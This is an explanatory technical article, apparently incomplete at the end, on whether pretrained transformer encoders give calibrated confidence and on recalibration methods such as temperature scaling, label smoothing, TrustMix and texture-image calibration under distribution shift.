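# How reliable is the confidence of pretrained transformer encoders, and does it carry over to detection and other decoders?

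## What does it mean for an encoder's confidence to be reliable?

A pretrained transformer encoder is a neural network that turns an image or a text into a list of numbers, called a representation. Other networks, usually much smaller, use the representation to make predictions. A transformer cuts its input into pieces, such as square patches of a photograph or fragments of words, and repeatedly updates the numbers for each piece with a weighted mix of the numbers for all the others. "Pretrained" means that its developers trained it on a large, general dataset before it was used for a specific task. The standard examples are ViT (Vision Transformer) for images and BERT for text.

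Systems built on pretrained transformer encoders assign probabilities to their possible answers. A system's confidence is the probability of the answer it gives, and people act on it. For example, a clinic might send every scan below 90% confidence to a radiologist, which only works if confidence reflects how often the system is right. Most of the evidence on whether it does comes from classifiers, which choose one label per input. Encoders also feed larger output networks that outline objects, locate them or write text, and it is much less clear how far the classifier evidence applies to those.

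### Encoders, heads and decoders

A program might sort a satellite photograph into one of ten land-use classes. The encoder f maps the photograph x to a vector z = f(x), typically several hundred numbers long. A head, which is a small output layer, then computes one raw score, called a logit, for each class. In a linear head, the logits are Wz + b, where W is a matrix of weights and b is a vector of offsets. The softmax function raises e to the power of each logit and divides each result by their total, which gives ten positive numbers that add up to one. The largest is the confidence.

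Text works the same way. *Plex* (Tran, Liu and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant program whether the fuel will last to the current destination. The encoder turns the sentence into z, and the head must choose a topic. The right topic is the fuel level, but a weaker model in the paper's comparison chose navigation, apparently because of the word "destination".

Developers can adapt an encoder to a task in two main ways. They can freeze it, so that only the head learns, or fine-tune it, so that the encoder's weights change as well. Hekler, Kuhn and Buettner (2025), in *Beyond Overconfidence*, did both in turn for medical images. They first trained a new head on frozen layers, then unfroze the whole network and trained it further, with smaller steps in the early layers. The choice matters because fine-tuning changes z, while a frozen encoder gives an image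 the same z whatever is built on top of it.

A decoder is a larger output network that produces many linked predictions from one input. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026) attached one to frozen encoders for segmentation, which assigns a class to every pixel. Their decoder takes feature maps from four depths of the encoder, merges them from coarse to fine, and outputs class logits for each pixel. It produces about 50,000 softmax outputs for an image of 224 by 224 pixels, while the linear head produces one. Other decoders draw boxes around objects or generate text word by word.

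An encoder outputs a representation z, which contains no probabilities, so it has no calibration by itself. The head computes confidence from z as softmax(Wz + b), where W and b are the head's own parameters. Multiplying W and b by ten moves the confidence towards 1, and dividing them by ten moves it towards one over the number of classes, but neither changes z or the predicted class of any image.

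Trained heads also differ in this way, though less. Lehmann and colleagues put two kinds of head on the same 16 frozen encoders and measured the gap between confidence and accuracy with the expected calibration error, explained below. On clean images, this error averaged about 0.036 with a linear head and about 0.108 with a Gaussian-process head, a Bayesian alternative. Under heavy simulated cloud, the Gaussian-process head had the lower error. "A well-calibrated encoder" is therefore shorthand for an encoder that gave well-calibrated predictions with a particular head on particular data. Lehmann and colleagues use the same head design and training protocol for every encoder, which makes the comparison between encoders fair, but a different head might rank them differently.

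### Calibration and expected calibration error

A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right. Of 100 predictions made at confidence 0.8, about 80 should be correct. Guo, Pleiss and colleagues (2017), in *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, write the condition as

P(Ŷ = Y | P̂ = p) = p for every p between 0 and 1,

where Ŷ is the predicted class, Y the true class and P̂ the confidence. This version concerns only the top class. A stricter one demands that the whole vector of class probabilities be right: among all inputs that receive 0.6 for cat, 0.3 for fox and 0.1 for dog, 60% should be cats, 30% foxes and 10% dogs. With hundreds of classes almost no two inputs receive similar vectors, so nobody can check this directly from a realistic amount of data. Most papers settle for the top class.

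Even then, calibration is a property of a set of predictions. A single prediction at 0.8 is either right or wrong and can't show anything about it. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. It sorts predictions into bins of similar confidence, takes the absolute difference between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and averages these differences, with each bin weighted by its share of the predictions:

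ECE = Σ (nₘ / N) · |accuracyₘ − confidenceₘ|

Here nₘ is the number of predictions in bin m, and N is the total. Suppose a model makes 100 predictions that fall into two bins.

| Predictions | Confidence | Correct | Accuracy | Gap | Share × gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 0.95 | 51 | 0.85 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| 40 | 0.65 | 28 | 0.70 | 0.05 | 0.02 |

The ECE is 0.06 + 0.02 = 0.08. The model is overconfident in the upper bin and underconfident in the lower one. ECE does not show the direction of these errors, so some papers also report a signed gap, average confidence minus overall accuracy. Here the signed gap is 0.83 − 0.79 = 0.04, smaller than the ECE because the two errors partly cancel.

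A weakness of ECE is that it depends on how the predictions are binned. If all 100 predictions go into one bin, the ECE drops to 0.04, though the model hasn't changed. Fifteen bins are common, but Lehmann and colleagues give them equal width while Hekler and colleagues give them equal numbers of predictions, so small differences in ECE between papers don't mean much.

### Why a low ECE is not enough

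Suppose nine in ten scans at a clinic are healthy. A program that outputs "healthy, 0.9" for every scan is perfectly calibrated, because it is right nine times in ten, but it will never find a disease. This program is called the base-rate predictor, and it gets a perfect score on any measure of calibration alone.

A subtler version keeps a good model's predicted classes, and therefore its accuracy, but replaces every confidence with the model's average accuracy. Chidambaram and Ge (2024), in *Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models*, tried this on a widely used pretrained ViT that sorts photographs into the 1,000 classes of the ImageNet benchmark. They computed the average on 10,000 images and tested on another 40,000. ECE fell from 0.094 to 0.002, while temperature scaling, a serious correction method, reduced it only to 0.026. Accuracy was 85.1%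 in all three cases. Someone comparing only accuracy and ECE, which are often the only two numbers in a paper's main text, would choose the method that removed all information about which predictions to trust.

Proper scoring rules can detect the trick. Under such a rule, a model gets the best expected score by reporting the true probabilities. The two rules in common use are strictly proper, which means that reporting any other probabilities gives a worse expected score.

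The first is the log-likelihood, the average logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the true class. Papers usually report its negative, NLL, so that lower is better. A probability of 0.9 on the true class gives an NLL of 0.11, a probability of 0.01 gives 4.6, and a probability of zero gives infinity. The second is the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probabilities and the outcome (1 for the true class, 0 for the rest), summed over classes and averaged over inputs. In this form it ranges from 0 to 2. The textbook *Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Valdenegro-Toro, 2026) also divides the sum by the number of classes, so Brier scores from different sources may be on different scales.

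On the ViT, constant confidence raised NLL from 0.65 to 1.45 and the Brier score from 0.227 to 0.275. Chidambaram and Ge had to choose how to distribute the leftover probability, and spreading it evenly over the other 999 classes accounts for some of the increase in NLL. The Brier score also got worse, though, and either metric would have been enough to detect the constant confidence.

The 100 predictions in the table show what these scores add. Apply the Brier idea to the plain question of whether each prediction is correct, using the squared difference between the confidence and 1 or 0:

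- The original confidences, 0.95 and 0.65, score 0.1675.
- Corrected confidences of 0.85 and 0.70 score 0.1605.
- A constant confidence of 0.79 scores 0.1659.

Both replacements have an ECE of zero, but their Brier scores differ because a proper score is the sum of two parts, which Valdenegro-Toro calls calibration loss and refinement loss. The original's score of 0.1675 consists of 0.0070 for miscalibration and 0.1605 for the uncertainty that remains after perfect correction. The constant has no calibration loss, but its refinement loss is higher, at 0.1659, because it no longer separates the group that is right 85% of the time from the group that is right 70% of the time. Its total is still lower than the original's, because removing the miscalibration lowers the score slightly more than losing the separation raises it. So a better Brier score doesn't prove that a model is more informative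 either, and it makes sense to report both kinds of measure.

### Telling right answers from wrong ones

Often nobody needs the exact probability. What counts is whether the doubtful cases come out with lower confidence than the safe ones.

Selective prediction puts this to use by answering when confidence is above a threshold and otherwise abstaining, perhaps passing the case to a person. Coverage is the share of inputs the system answers, and risk is the error rate among those. In the example, answering every input gives a risk of 21% at full coverage, while answering only the 60 high-confidence cases gives a risk of 15% at 60% coverage. Sweeping the threshold from high to low traces a risk–coverage curve, which is often summarized by the area under it (lower is better). If confidence is the same for every input, the system can't use it to choose which inputs to answer.

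Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection applies the same idea to inputs that don't belong to the task. Tran and colleagues describe a dog-breed classifier that is shown a coyote. None of its classes is right, so the best it can do is flag the input. The simplest flag is a low maximum softmax probability. The standard measure of detection is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, which equals the probability that a randomly drawn dog receives higher confidence than a randomly drawn coyote. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and 0.5 is no better than chance.

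Both measures depend only on the order of the confidences, so a model can do well on them and still be badly calibrated. *Towards Understanding Why Label Smoothing Degrades Selective Classification* (Xia, Laurent and colleagues, 2024) gives an extreme example in which every true probability is raised to the power of 1,000. The confidences become far too small, but their order doesn't change, so selective prediction still works as well as possible. The constant predictor has the opposite problem, because it is perfectly calibrated but gives every input the same confidence.

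### Temperature scaling and label smoothing

The simplest way to correct an overconfident model is recalibration, which adjusts its probabilities after training without changing the network. The most popular form, temperature scaling, divides every logit by a single number T, the temperature, before the softmax.

For three classes with logits (4, 2, 0), the probabilities at temperature T = 1 are 0.87, 0.12 and 0.02. Raising T to 2 halves the logits to (2, 1, 0) and changes the probabilities to 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The first class is still predicted, but with much less confidence. As T grows, all three probabilities approach one third, and as T shrinks towards zero, the first class's probability approaches 1.

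To find T, developers set aside labelled examples that the model hasn't trained on and choose the value that gives the lowest NLL on them. Lehmann and colleagues use 400 images for this. *The Well-Tempered Classifier* (Mattei and Loureiro, 2026) shows that the search is easy because the loss is a convex function of 1/T, with a single best value as long as the model gets at least one held-out example wrong. If it gets none wrong, the loss keeps falling as T goes to zero, and fitting T makes the model completely certain. This is a risk when the model is accurate and the held-out set is small. One fix is to forbid temperatures below 1.

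Guo and colleagues popularized temperature scaling. On a 110-layer convolutional network trained on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 classes, it cut ECE from 16.5% to 1.3%. They also tried matrix scaling, which multiplies the logits by a full matrix and adds an offset. ECE rose to 25.5%, worse than with no correction, most likely because fitting 10,100 parameters for the 100 classes overfit the held-out data. Flexible rescaling can also change the predicted class. Mattei and Loureiro prove that temperature scaling is the only linear rescaling of the logits that never changes it.

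Temperature scaling can, however, change the order of confidence between inputs when there are more than two classes. An input with logits (3, 0, 0) has confidence 0.91 at T = 1, and one with logits (2, 0, −20) has 0.88. At T = 2, their confidences are 0.69 and 0.73. Recalibration can therefore slightly improve or worsen selective prediction.

Label smoothing acts earlier, during training. Ordinary training gives the network a target of 1 for the correct class and 0 for the rest, which rewards ever larger logits. Label smoothing mixes that target with a uniform distribution, so the correct class gets 1 − ε + ε/K and each other class gets ε/K, where K is the number of classes and ε is usually around 0.1. With three classes and ε = 0.1, the target (1, 0, 0) becomes roughly (0.93, 0.03, 0.03). Müller, Kornblith and Hinton (2019), in *When Does Label Smoothing Help?*, found that this improves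 calibration, but also that it pulls the representations of each class into tight clusters and discards information about how classes resemble one another. Temperature scaling leaves z unchanged, whereas an encoder trained with label smoothing passes the altered representation on to whatever head or decoder comes next.

Label smoothing can also make confidence worse at ranking correct predictions above wrong ones. Xia and colleagues trained a ViT and a convolutional network on ImageNet, varying only the amount of smoothing. More smoothing made selective prediction worse. When they allowed only 1% error among the accepted answers, the smoothed models could answer almost nothing. Their explanation is that the smoothed loss pushes the top logit down harder when the prediction is likely to be correct than when it is likely to be wrong, so right answers lose more confidence than mistakes. A training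 recipe can thus lower ECE while making the confidence less useful for deciding when to abstain.

### Changing data and two kinds of uncertainty

Each of these measurements applies only to the data it was made on. Distribution shift is any difference between the data that shaped a model and the data it meets in use. Tran and colleagues illustrate the main types with their dog classifier. Under covariate shift, the inputs look different but the labels still apply, as when drawings replace photographs. Under subpopulation shift, only part of the original range appears, such as only terriers. Under semantic shift, the classes themselves are new, as with the coyote. A model should predict well with calibrated confidence under the first two, and detect inputs from the new classes under the third. There is no general reason to expect a temperature fitted on clean photographs to suit drawings, because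 the fit used no drawings.

It also helps to know why a model is uncertain. Data uncertainty comes from noise or ambiguity in the data. For example, human labellers may disagree about whether a photograph shows a Shih Tzu or a Lhasa Apso, and more training examples won't settle it. Model uncertainty comes from limited knowledge of the right model. Valdenegro-Toro describes a training set with 100 dogs and one cat, which produces a model that does badly on cats and would improve with more of them. A softmax output of 0.5 for each of two classes doesn't show which kind of uncertainty caused it. Ensembles average several trained networks, and Bayesian methods keep a range of plausible weights. Both are meant to detect model uncertainty by checking whether other reasonable models would disagree.

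*Uncertainty in Physics and AI* (2026) points out that the line between data and model uncertainty depends on the class of models considered, since a richer model may explain what a simpler one has to treat as noise. *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* (2024), whose title uses the technical names for data and model uncertainty, goes further and argues that the usual two-way view contradicts itself. For example, if a frozen encoder maps two breeds to the same z, no amount of extra training data will let a head separate them. This uncertainty is irreducible for the head, but a better encoder would remove it.

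### Four senses of carrying over

A decoder may share its encoder with a classifier, but it can use different layers, it has many more trained weights between the representation and the answer, and it often has a different standard of correctness. For example, an object detector is wrong if it puts the right class in the wrong place. A finding about classifiers can "carry over" to a decoder in four senses, and it may hold in some but not others.

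- The ranking of encoders carries over if encoder A, better calibrated than encoder B with a linear head, is still better with the decoder. The error values themselves may all change. A common measure is Kendall's τ, which is 1 when two rankings agree completely, around 0 when they are unrelated and −1 when one reverses the other.
- The benefit of a method carries over if a recipe that helped the classifier also helps the decoder once someone applies it afresh. For temperature scaling, that means fitting a new T on the decoder's own held-out predictions.
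- A fitted correction carries over if the old number still works without refitting. This is a much stronger demand, because a temperature suits logits of a particular size. If T = 2 was right for the logits (4, 2, 0), the proper confidence is 0.67. An output network that already gives (2, 1, 0) has that confidence to begin with, and dividing by 2 again would drag it down to 0.51.
- An uncertainty score carries over if a number that flagged the classifier's errors, or inputs foreign to it, does the same for the decoder. The score might be the maximum softmax probability, or the distance between z and the representations of the training examples. With a frozen encoder, that distance is the same number whichever output network follows. The errors it has to predict are not the same, since a badly drawn outline or a missed pedestrian has no counterpart in a classifier that gives one label per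 image.

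## Are vision encoders calibrated, and does recalibration survive a change of data?

Neural networks' reputation for overconfidence comes largely from a 2017 paper by Guo and colleagues. They compared two convolutional networks, which slide small filters across an image, on the 100-class CIFAR-100 dataset. The average confidence of LeNet, a five-layer design from 1998, was close to its accuracy. A 110-layer ResNet was more accurate, but its average confidence was well above its accuracy.

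Guo and colleagues then varied the network design and found that ECE was higher in deeper and wider networks, and in those with batch normalization (which rescales the signals between layers) or little weight decay (a penalty on large weights). They suggest, without claiming to have proved it, that a large network soon classifies nearly every training image correctly, and can then lower its training loss only by becoming more confident. During part of one training run, test error fell from 29% to 27% while NLL on the test images got worse.

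Four years later, Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues (2021), in *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks*, checked whether newer designs had the same problem. They evaluated 180 models from 16 families on ImageNet and 78 variants of it. Seventy-five of the variants come from ImageNet-C, which applies 15 corruptions, such as blur and pixelation, at five severities. The other three are ImageNet-V2 (new photographs collected by the original procedure), ImageNet-R (drawings, sculptures and other renditions) and ImageNet-A (photographs picked because a ResNet-50 gets them wrong). They fitted each model's temperature on 10,000 clean images and used the same temperature on all the other sets.

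ViT and MLP-Mixer, which uses neither convolutions nor attention, were among the best-calibrated families and were also very accurate. ECE generally rose with corruption severity, but more slowly for these two families than for the others, with or without temperature scaling. Larger models were slightly worse calibrated than smaller ones on clean images but better calibrated on badly corrupted ones.

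The amount of pretraining data made little difference to calibration. Minderer and colleagues pretrained BiT, a family of ResNets, on 1.3 million, 12.8 million or 300 million images before fine-tuning it on ImageNet. After temperature scaling, the smaller version's ECE was 0.0185, 0.0182 and 0.0185, respectively. They concluded that architecture probably matters more, and speculated that omitting convolutions helps.

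They also compared two ViTs when a user can abstain on low-confidence predictions for a fixed penalty. The larger model had an error rate of 11.8% and an ECE of 0.017, while the smaller one had an error rate of 19.4% and an ECE of 0.010. The larger model had a lower total penalty at every abstention penalty and abstention rate they tried, so differences in ECE of this size matter less than a few points of accuracy.

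### Newer models are often underconfident

Hekler and colleagues tested six models, three of which they call current-generation, and found underconfidence, the opposite of the bias Guo and colleagues had reported.

| Model | Type | Training before the final stage on ImageNet | Group |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | convolutional | none | traditional |
| Swin-S3-B | transformer | none | traditional |
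| ViT-B/16 | transformer | full ImageNet collection | traditional |
| BEiT-B/16 | transformer | full collection, first by filling in masked patches, then with labels | current |
| EVA-S/14 | transformer | full collection, by filling in masked patches | current |
| ConvNeXt-B | convolutional | full collection | current |

The full ImageNet collection has about 14 million images in some 21,000 classes. The final stage uses the familiar subset of 1,000 classes.

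On clean ImageNet photographs, ConvNeXt was right 86.2% of the time and had an ECE of 0.094. ViT was less accurate, at 81.8%, but its ECE was only 0.038. All three current models were underconfident. Temperature scaling, fitted on a tenth of the images, cut ConvNeXt's ECE to 0.016 and ViT's to 0.021. So most of ConvNeXt's calibration error was a uniform bias that a single temperature could remove. Temperature scaling barely changed Swin's ECE.

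On the 95 corrupted sets, made with 19 kinds of corruption at five severity levels, the ECE of the traditional models rose with severity, as in earlier work, but the ECE of the current models surprisingly fell. On ImageNet-V2, the current models' ECE dropped by 0.022 to 0.037, while the traditional models' ECE rose by 0.016 to 0.051. On the much harder ImageNet-A, the traditional models' calibration got far worse, while that of the current models changed little.

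Calibration error can fall on worse photographs if the model starts out underconfident. As photographs get worse, accuracy usually falls faster than confidence. This makes an overconfident model more overconfident, but an underconfident model becomes better calibrated until its confidence matches its accuracy, and only after that does it become overconfident.

Suppose a two-class model gives every clean photograph a confidence of 0.80 and is right 90% of the time, so its ECE is 0.10. On blurred photographs, its confidence falls to 0.70 and its accuracy to 70%, so its ECE is zero even though its error rate has tripled. Temperature scaling on the clean photographs gives T = 0.63, which raises confidence there from 0.80 to 0.90 and reduces ECE to zero. Applied to the blurred photographs, the same T raises confidence from 0.70 to 0.79 and increases ECE from zero to 0.09.

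EVA behaved similarly. Temperature scaling raised its ECE by 0.018 at corruption level 4 and by 0.034 at level 5, and the other recalibration methods that Hekler and colleagues tried also raised it at those levels. Recalibration hurt EVA even on ImageNet-V2, a mild shift. It helped ConvNeXt on ImageNet-V2 but hurt it on ImageNet-A. ViT and ResNet, which didn't start out underconfident, still benefited on both datasets. With satellite-image encoders, Lehmann and colleagues found that temperature scaling raised one encoder's ECE by 0.039 under the heaviest corruption and lowered another's by 0.025.

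Hekler and colleagues describe the current models as more robust. Minderer and colleagues had already seen the same pattern in one family, EfficientNet-NoisyStudent, but interpreted it less favorably. That family was underconfident on clean images, and its ECE improved under corruption. After temperature scaling, its ECE instead rose with the severity of the corruption, as it did for the other models. In their account, an underconfident model is calibrated only for a particular amount of shift.

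Both descriptions are partly right. On ImageNet-V2, the two groups in Hekler and colleagues' study moved by similar amounts in opposite directions, which looks like the cancellation in the invented example. On the harder sets, though, the gap between confidence and accuracy changed less in the current models than in the traditional ones. Even after recalibration, the current models' ECE stayed below the traditional models' under severe shift, so a lucky starting point can't explain their advantage there.

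### Where the underconfidence comes from

Hekler and colleagues leave the cause of the underconfidence open and list architecture, pretraining data, data augmentation and regularization as candidates. Their table of models shows that the underconfidence isn't limited to one architecture, since BEiT and EVA are transformers and ConvNeXt is convolutional. It also doesn't come from the full ImageNet collection alone, since ViT and ConvNeXt were both pretrained on it.

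The training recipe is a more likely explanation. EfficientNet-NoisyStudent was the only model family in Minderer and colleagues' main comparison trained with label smoothing. They also trained a convolutional network, EfficientNet-B4, with different amounts of smoothing. Before temperature scaling, the smoothed versions had the lowest ECE, and the best amount of smoothing depended on how corrupted the images were. After temperature scaling, the unsmoothed version was best at every level of corruption. Label smoothing had mainly lowered confidence overall.

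Calibration also varies a lot between versions of ViT. Hekler and colleagues measured an ECE of 0.038 on clean ImageNet. Ziomek, Osborne and Teh (2026), in *TrustMix*, measured 0.058 for the ViT-B/16 from the torchvision library, and Chidambaram and Ge's ViT had 0.094. Differences in binning account for some of the spread, but probably not for a factor of two and a half. A finding that ViT is well calibrated therefore applies only to the pretrained weights that were tested, and any others have to be measured separately.

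### Medical images reverse the picture

Hekler and colleagues then took four of the architectures (ResNet, ViT, ConvNeXt and BEiT), all pretrained on ImageNet, and fine-tuned them on medical images. The datasets were breast ultrasounds (780 images, benign or malignant), skin lesions (10,015 images, seven types), retinal scans (109,309 images, four classes) and chest X-rays of children (5,586 images, pneumonia or not).

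The two convolutional networks, ResNet and ConvNeXt, were more accurate and better calibrated than the two transformers on all four tasks, so the trade-off between accuracy and calibration disappeared. On ImageNet, by contrast, ConvNeXt had a much higher ECE than ViT. The odd behaviour under shift also disappeared. When 15 kinds of corruption were applied to the skin images, ECE rose along with the error rate for every model, including ConvNeXt and BEiT. BEiT's ECE rose least, but ConvNeXt's was still the lowest.

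They attribute the first result to convolutions being well suited to standardized medical images, where the diagnosis depends on fine local texture. That is plausible, but they didn't test it. They attribute the second to training, arguing that stable behaviour under shift comes especially from large-scale pretraining on similar images, and not from architecture. The same architectures did behave differently in the medical experiment, so architecture can't be the only cause. But this doesn't show that pretraining is the cause, because the medical models also had new heads, a new fine-tuning recipe and far fewer classes, and any of these could have removed the underconfidence.

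Calibration results on the smallest dataset, the breast images, are also uncertain because it has only 780 images for training, validation and testing together. If a test set had 150 images split equally into 15 bins, each bin would hold ten. Even a perfectly calibrated model with a confidence of 0.8 would have a measured ECE near 0.10, because the number of correct answers in each bin would differ from the expected eight by about one on average. The convolutional advantage is more believable because it also appeared on the large retinal dataset.

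Recalibration worked about as well on skin lesions as on ImageNet, but less well on the other three medical tasks. Temperature scaling was the most reliable method on the medical data, although flexible curves had beaten it on clean ImageNet.

### Recalibration beyond a single temperature

The main flexible curve is isotonic regression. It sorts held-out predictions by confidence and fits a step function that never decreases, choosing the steps that minimize the squared difference between the corrected confidence and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Suppose three equally large groups have confidences of 0.6, 0.7 and 0.8 and accuracies of 0.65, 0.60 and 0.85. The second group's accuracy is lower than the first's, so isotonic regression merges the two and gives both 0.625, while the third gets 0.85. With many classes, one version fits a single step function to all the probabilities pooled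 together, which keeps the predicted class. Another fits one step function per class and can change the prediction.

A step function can correct a model that is overconfident when its confidence is high and underconfident when it is lower, which a single temperature can't do. But it is still fitted only on familiar data. Like temperature scaling, it gives two photographs with the same predicted probabilities the same correction, even if one is sharp and the other is badly corrupted.

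In *Post Hoc Uncertainty Calibration for Domain Drift Scenarios*, Tomani (2021) transforms the held-out images before fitting the correction, so that the fit includes some degraded data. This improved calibration under shift across a range of architectures. However, the transformations have to resemble the shift that eventually occurs, which developers can rarely predict.

Density-aware calibration (DAC) instead uses the network's representations of the input. It measures how far the input lies from its nearest neighbours among the training examples at several layers, and raises the temperature when that distance is large. Developers can add it to other calibration methods, such as temperature scaling or isotonic regression.

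Energy-based calibration also sets a temperature for each input, but uses only the logits. The energy of an input with logits z is

F(z) = −log Σ exp(zₖ),

which is low when at least one logit is large. The method fits one bell curve, P₁, to the energies of correctly classified held-out images. It fits another, P₂, to the energies of misclassified images together with some OOD images. The temperature is then

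T(z) = T₀ − θ₁P₁(F(z)) + θ₂P₂(F(z)),

where T₀ is the ordinary fitted temperature and θ₁ and θ₂ are two more fitted numbers. An input whose energy is typical of mistakes gets a higher temperature, and therefore a lower confidence.

The OOD images in this recipe can be unrelated to the task, and the standard choice is a set of texture photographs. Developers can use the same images with any recalibration method by giving each one a uniform label, with a probability of 1/K for each of K classes, and adding them to the held-out set. In temperature scaling, the texture images raise the temperature T, because the best prediction for a uniform label is a uniform distribution, which requires an infinite temperature. The higher temperature makes the model less confident on all images, including familiar ones.

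TrustMix, a method from Ziomek and colleagues, blends the model's logits with a fixed fallback, a broad distribution based on the model's typical logits on training data. How much it trusts the model depends on how far the input's representation lies from the average training representation, taking into account how much each direction normally varies (the Mahalanobis distance). A small network turns that distance into a trust weight between 0 and 1 that never increases as the distance grows. The method fits all this on clean held-out images, which works because some clean images are more unusual than others. Removing the most unusual ones from the held-out set usually hurt the method much more than removing the same number at random.

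Ziomek and colleagues compared these methods on the torchvision ViT-B/16. They fitted each one on half of the clean ImageNet validation set and tested it on the other half, both clean and with a random corruption at the highest severity.

| Method | ECE, clean | ECE, corrupted | NLL, clean | NLL, corrupted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recalibration | 0.058 | 0.028 | 0.84 | 3.25 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.034 | 0.101 | 0.79 | 3.27 |
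| Isotonic regression (per class) | 0.022 | 0.113 | 1.06 | 9.60 |
| Density-aware calibration | 0.037 | 0.074 | 0.79 | 3.24 |
| TrustMix | 0.018 | 0.021 | 0.74 | 3.28 |

The first two rows show the same pattern that Hekler and colleagues found, on another model. Without recalibration, the ViT's ECE halves under corruption. With temperature scaling, its ECE on corrupted images is more than three times as high as without it. Density-aware calibration reverses only part of this increase. Isotonic regression has the second-best ECE on clean images but by far the worst NLL on corrupted ones, probably because its step function can assign a class a probability at or near zero, which NLL penalizes heavily when that class is correct.

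TrustMix has the lowest ECE in both columns. On corrupted images, however, its advantage over no recalibration is within the margin of error, and its NLL is slightly higher. It therefore improves calibration on clean images without worsening it on corrupted ones.

By contrast, a convolutional network in the same paper had an ECE on CIFAR-100 of 0.063 on clean images and 0.288 on corrupted ones. Temperature scaling lowered these to 0.041 and 0.225. As one would expect of an overconfident network, the correction also helped on the corrupted images, but it was far too small.

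### Real shifts on eight tasks

Images from a new camera, hospital or population can differ in ways that blurring and pixelation don't reproduce. Roschewitz, Mehta and colleagues (2025), in *Where are we with calibration under dataset shift in image classification?*, trained 420 models on eight tasks with naturally occurring shifts.

Four of the tasks are medical. In one, the models were trained to recognize tumours in tissue slides from three hospitals and tested on slides from two others with different staining. In another, they were trained to grade breast density on images from one mammography scanner and tested on images from others. In the remaining tasks, the models were trained on ordinary photographs and tested on images from new camera locations, new subtypes of the same classes, or sketches and clip art.

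For each task, they trained six architectures from random weights, including a ViT and a ConvNeXt. They also fine-tuned four pretrained encoders: DINOv2 and MAE, which were pretrained on images alone, and CLIP and SigLIP, which were pretrained on images with captions. For medical tasks, they added a fifth, BioMedCLIP. They combined each model with five training losses and ten recalibration methods, and reported ECE and the Brier score on familiar and shifted data.

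Classifiers built on the pretrained encoders were better calibrated than those trained from scratch, on both familiar and shifted data and regardless of the recalibration method. A ViT-Base initialized with DINOv2 weights also beat one initialized with random weights, so model size doesn't explain the difference. Recalibrating the pretrained models still substantially reduced their calibration error under shift.

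Among recalibration methods, exposure to the texture images made the most difference. Methods fitted with them were better calibrated under shift, even on X-rays and tissue slides, which look nothing like textures. Energy-based calibration had previously outperformed other methods on artificial corruptions, but only it had used OOD images. When Roschewitz and colleagues gave every method the same images, they found no significant differences between methods. Plain temperature scaling with texture images was the most consistent, and for the pretrained encoders it gave the best average over familiar and shifted data on six of the eight tasks. The researchers chose to use about one texture image for every ten ordinary held-out images. Density-aware calibration improved calibration considerably on mammograms, worsened it in some combinations on tissue slides, and changed it little on several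 other tasks.

On five of the eight tasks, Roschewitz and colleagues found that lower calibration error under shift came with higher calibration error on familiar data. Given how the texture images work, this trade-off is hard to avoid with a single temperature, which lowers confidence on shifted and familiar inputs alike.

Training losses show the same trade-off. Without recalibration, the best loss combined label smoothing with entropy regularization, which rewards the model for spreading out its probabilities. For models trained from scratch, it gave the lowest ECE under shift on seven of the eight tasks, and about half the ECE of ordinary training on two of them. After recalibration, no loss was consistently better than ordinary training. This agrees with Minderer and colleagues' experiment on label smoothing, since a fitted temperature will undo the effect of a loss that mainly lowers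 confidence.

Roschewitz and colleagues also built ensembles by averaging the predictions of three models drawn at random from those already trained, so the members could have different architectures or start from different encoders. With every recalibration strategy, the ensembles were better calibrated under shift than their members, and ensembles of fine-tuned encoders gave the best results in the study.

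Recalibrating each ensemble member before averaging worked better under shift, while averaging before recalibrating usually worked better on familiar data. This is probably because averaging lowers confidence wherever members disagree. On familiar data, this leaves an ensemble of calibrated members somewhat underconfident, which a final temperature corrects, but under shift the lower confidence is useful.

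The advice about texture images also reverses for ensembles. Adding these images often made calibration worse under shift, particularly on the retinal, breast and tissue tasks, and did even more harm on familiar data. Disagreement between the members already lowers an ensemble's confidence, so adding the images probably lowers it too far. For ensembles, Roschewitz and colleagues recommend ordinary temperature scaling of each member before averaging.

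### Do the studies disagree about pretraining?

The three large comparisons appear to conflict. Minderer and colleagues find that more pretraining data doesn't affect calibration. Hekler and colleagues find that recent, heavily pretrained models are worse calibrated on clean ImageNet. Roschewitz and colleagues find that pretrained encoders are better calibrated everywhere.

The two studies mostly compare different things. Minderer and colleagues compared different amounts of pretraining, all of them large, and then fine-tuned every network on more than a million labelled images. Roschewitz and colleagues compared pretraining with none, on tasks with far less labelled data, such as a retinal task with 35,126 training images. Models that start from random weights are less accurate there, and Minderer and colleagues found that accuracy and calibration are correlated under distribution shift.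 Some pretraining can therefore help a lot when the labelled dataset is small, even if extending an already large pretraining set to 300 million images adds nothing when the labelled dataset is large.

Hekler and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of pretraining, because their models differ in architecture, pretraining method and fine-tuning recipe at once. The traditional ViT and ConvNeXt had similar pretraining data. Their ImageNet models were finished classifiers from a public library, trained with whatever recipes their developers had used to maximize accuracy. Roschewitz and colleagues fine-tuned their own models, with the same choice of losses for every encoder.

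This difference also explains most of the conflict over recalibration. For an underconfident model, temperature scaling finds a T below 1, which raises confidence on shifted inputs, where accuracy is lower. For an overconfident model, it finds a T above 1, which helps on both familiar and shifted data, though usually not enough. A fitted T below 1 is therefore a warning that recalibration may do harm under shift. The rule against temperatures below 1, which guards against overfitting on small held-out sets, would also prevent this harm, but would leave the model underconfident on familiar data. Evaluating EVA or ConvNeXt on texture images would directly test whether Roschewitz and colleagues' advice extends to underconfident models, but Hekler and colleagues didn't do this.

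Minderer and colleagues suspected that convolutions hurt calibration, but Hekler and colleagues' medical results favour convolutions. Roschewitz and colleagues mostly report averages over architectures and over encoders, so they can't settle this disagreement, and their headline results don't show whether DINOv2, for example, is better calibrated than CLIP.

### CLIP and SigLIP without a trained head

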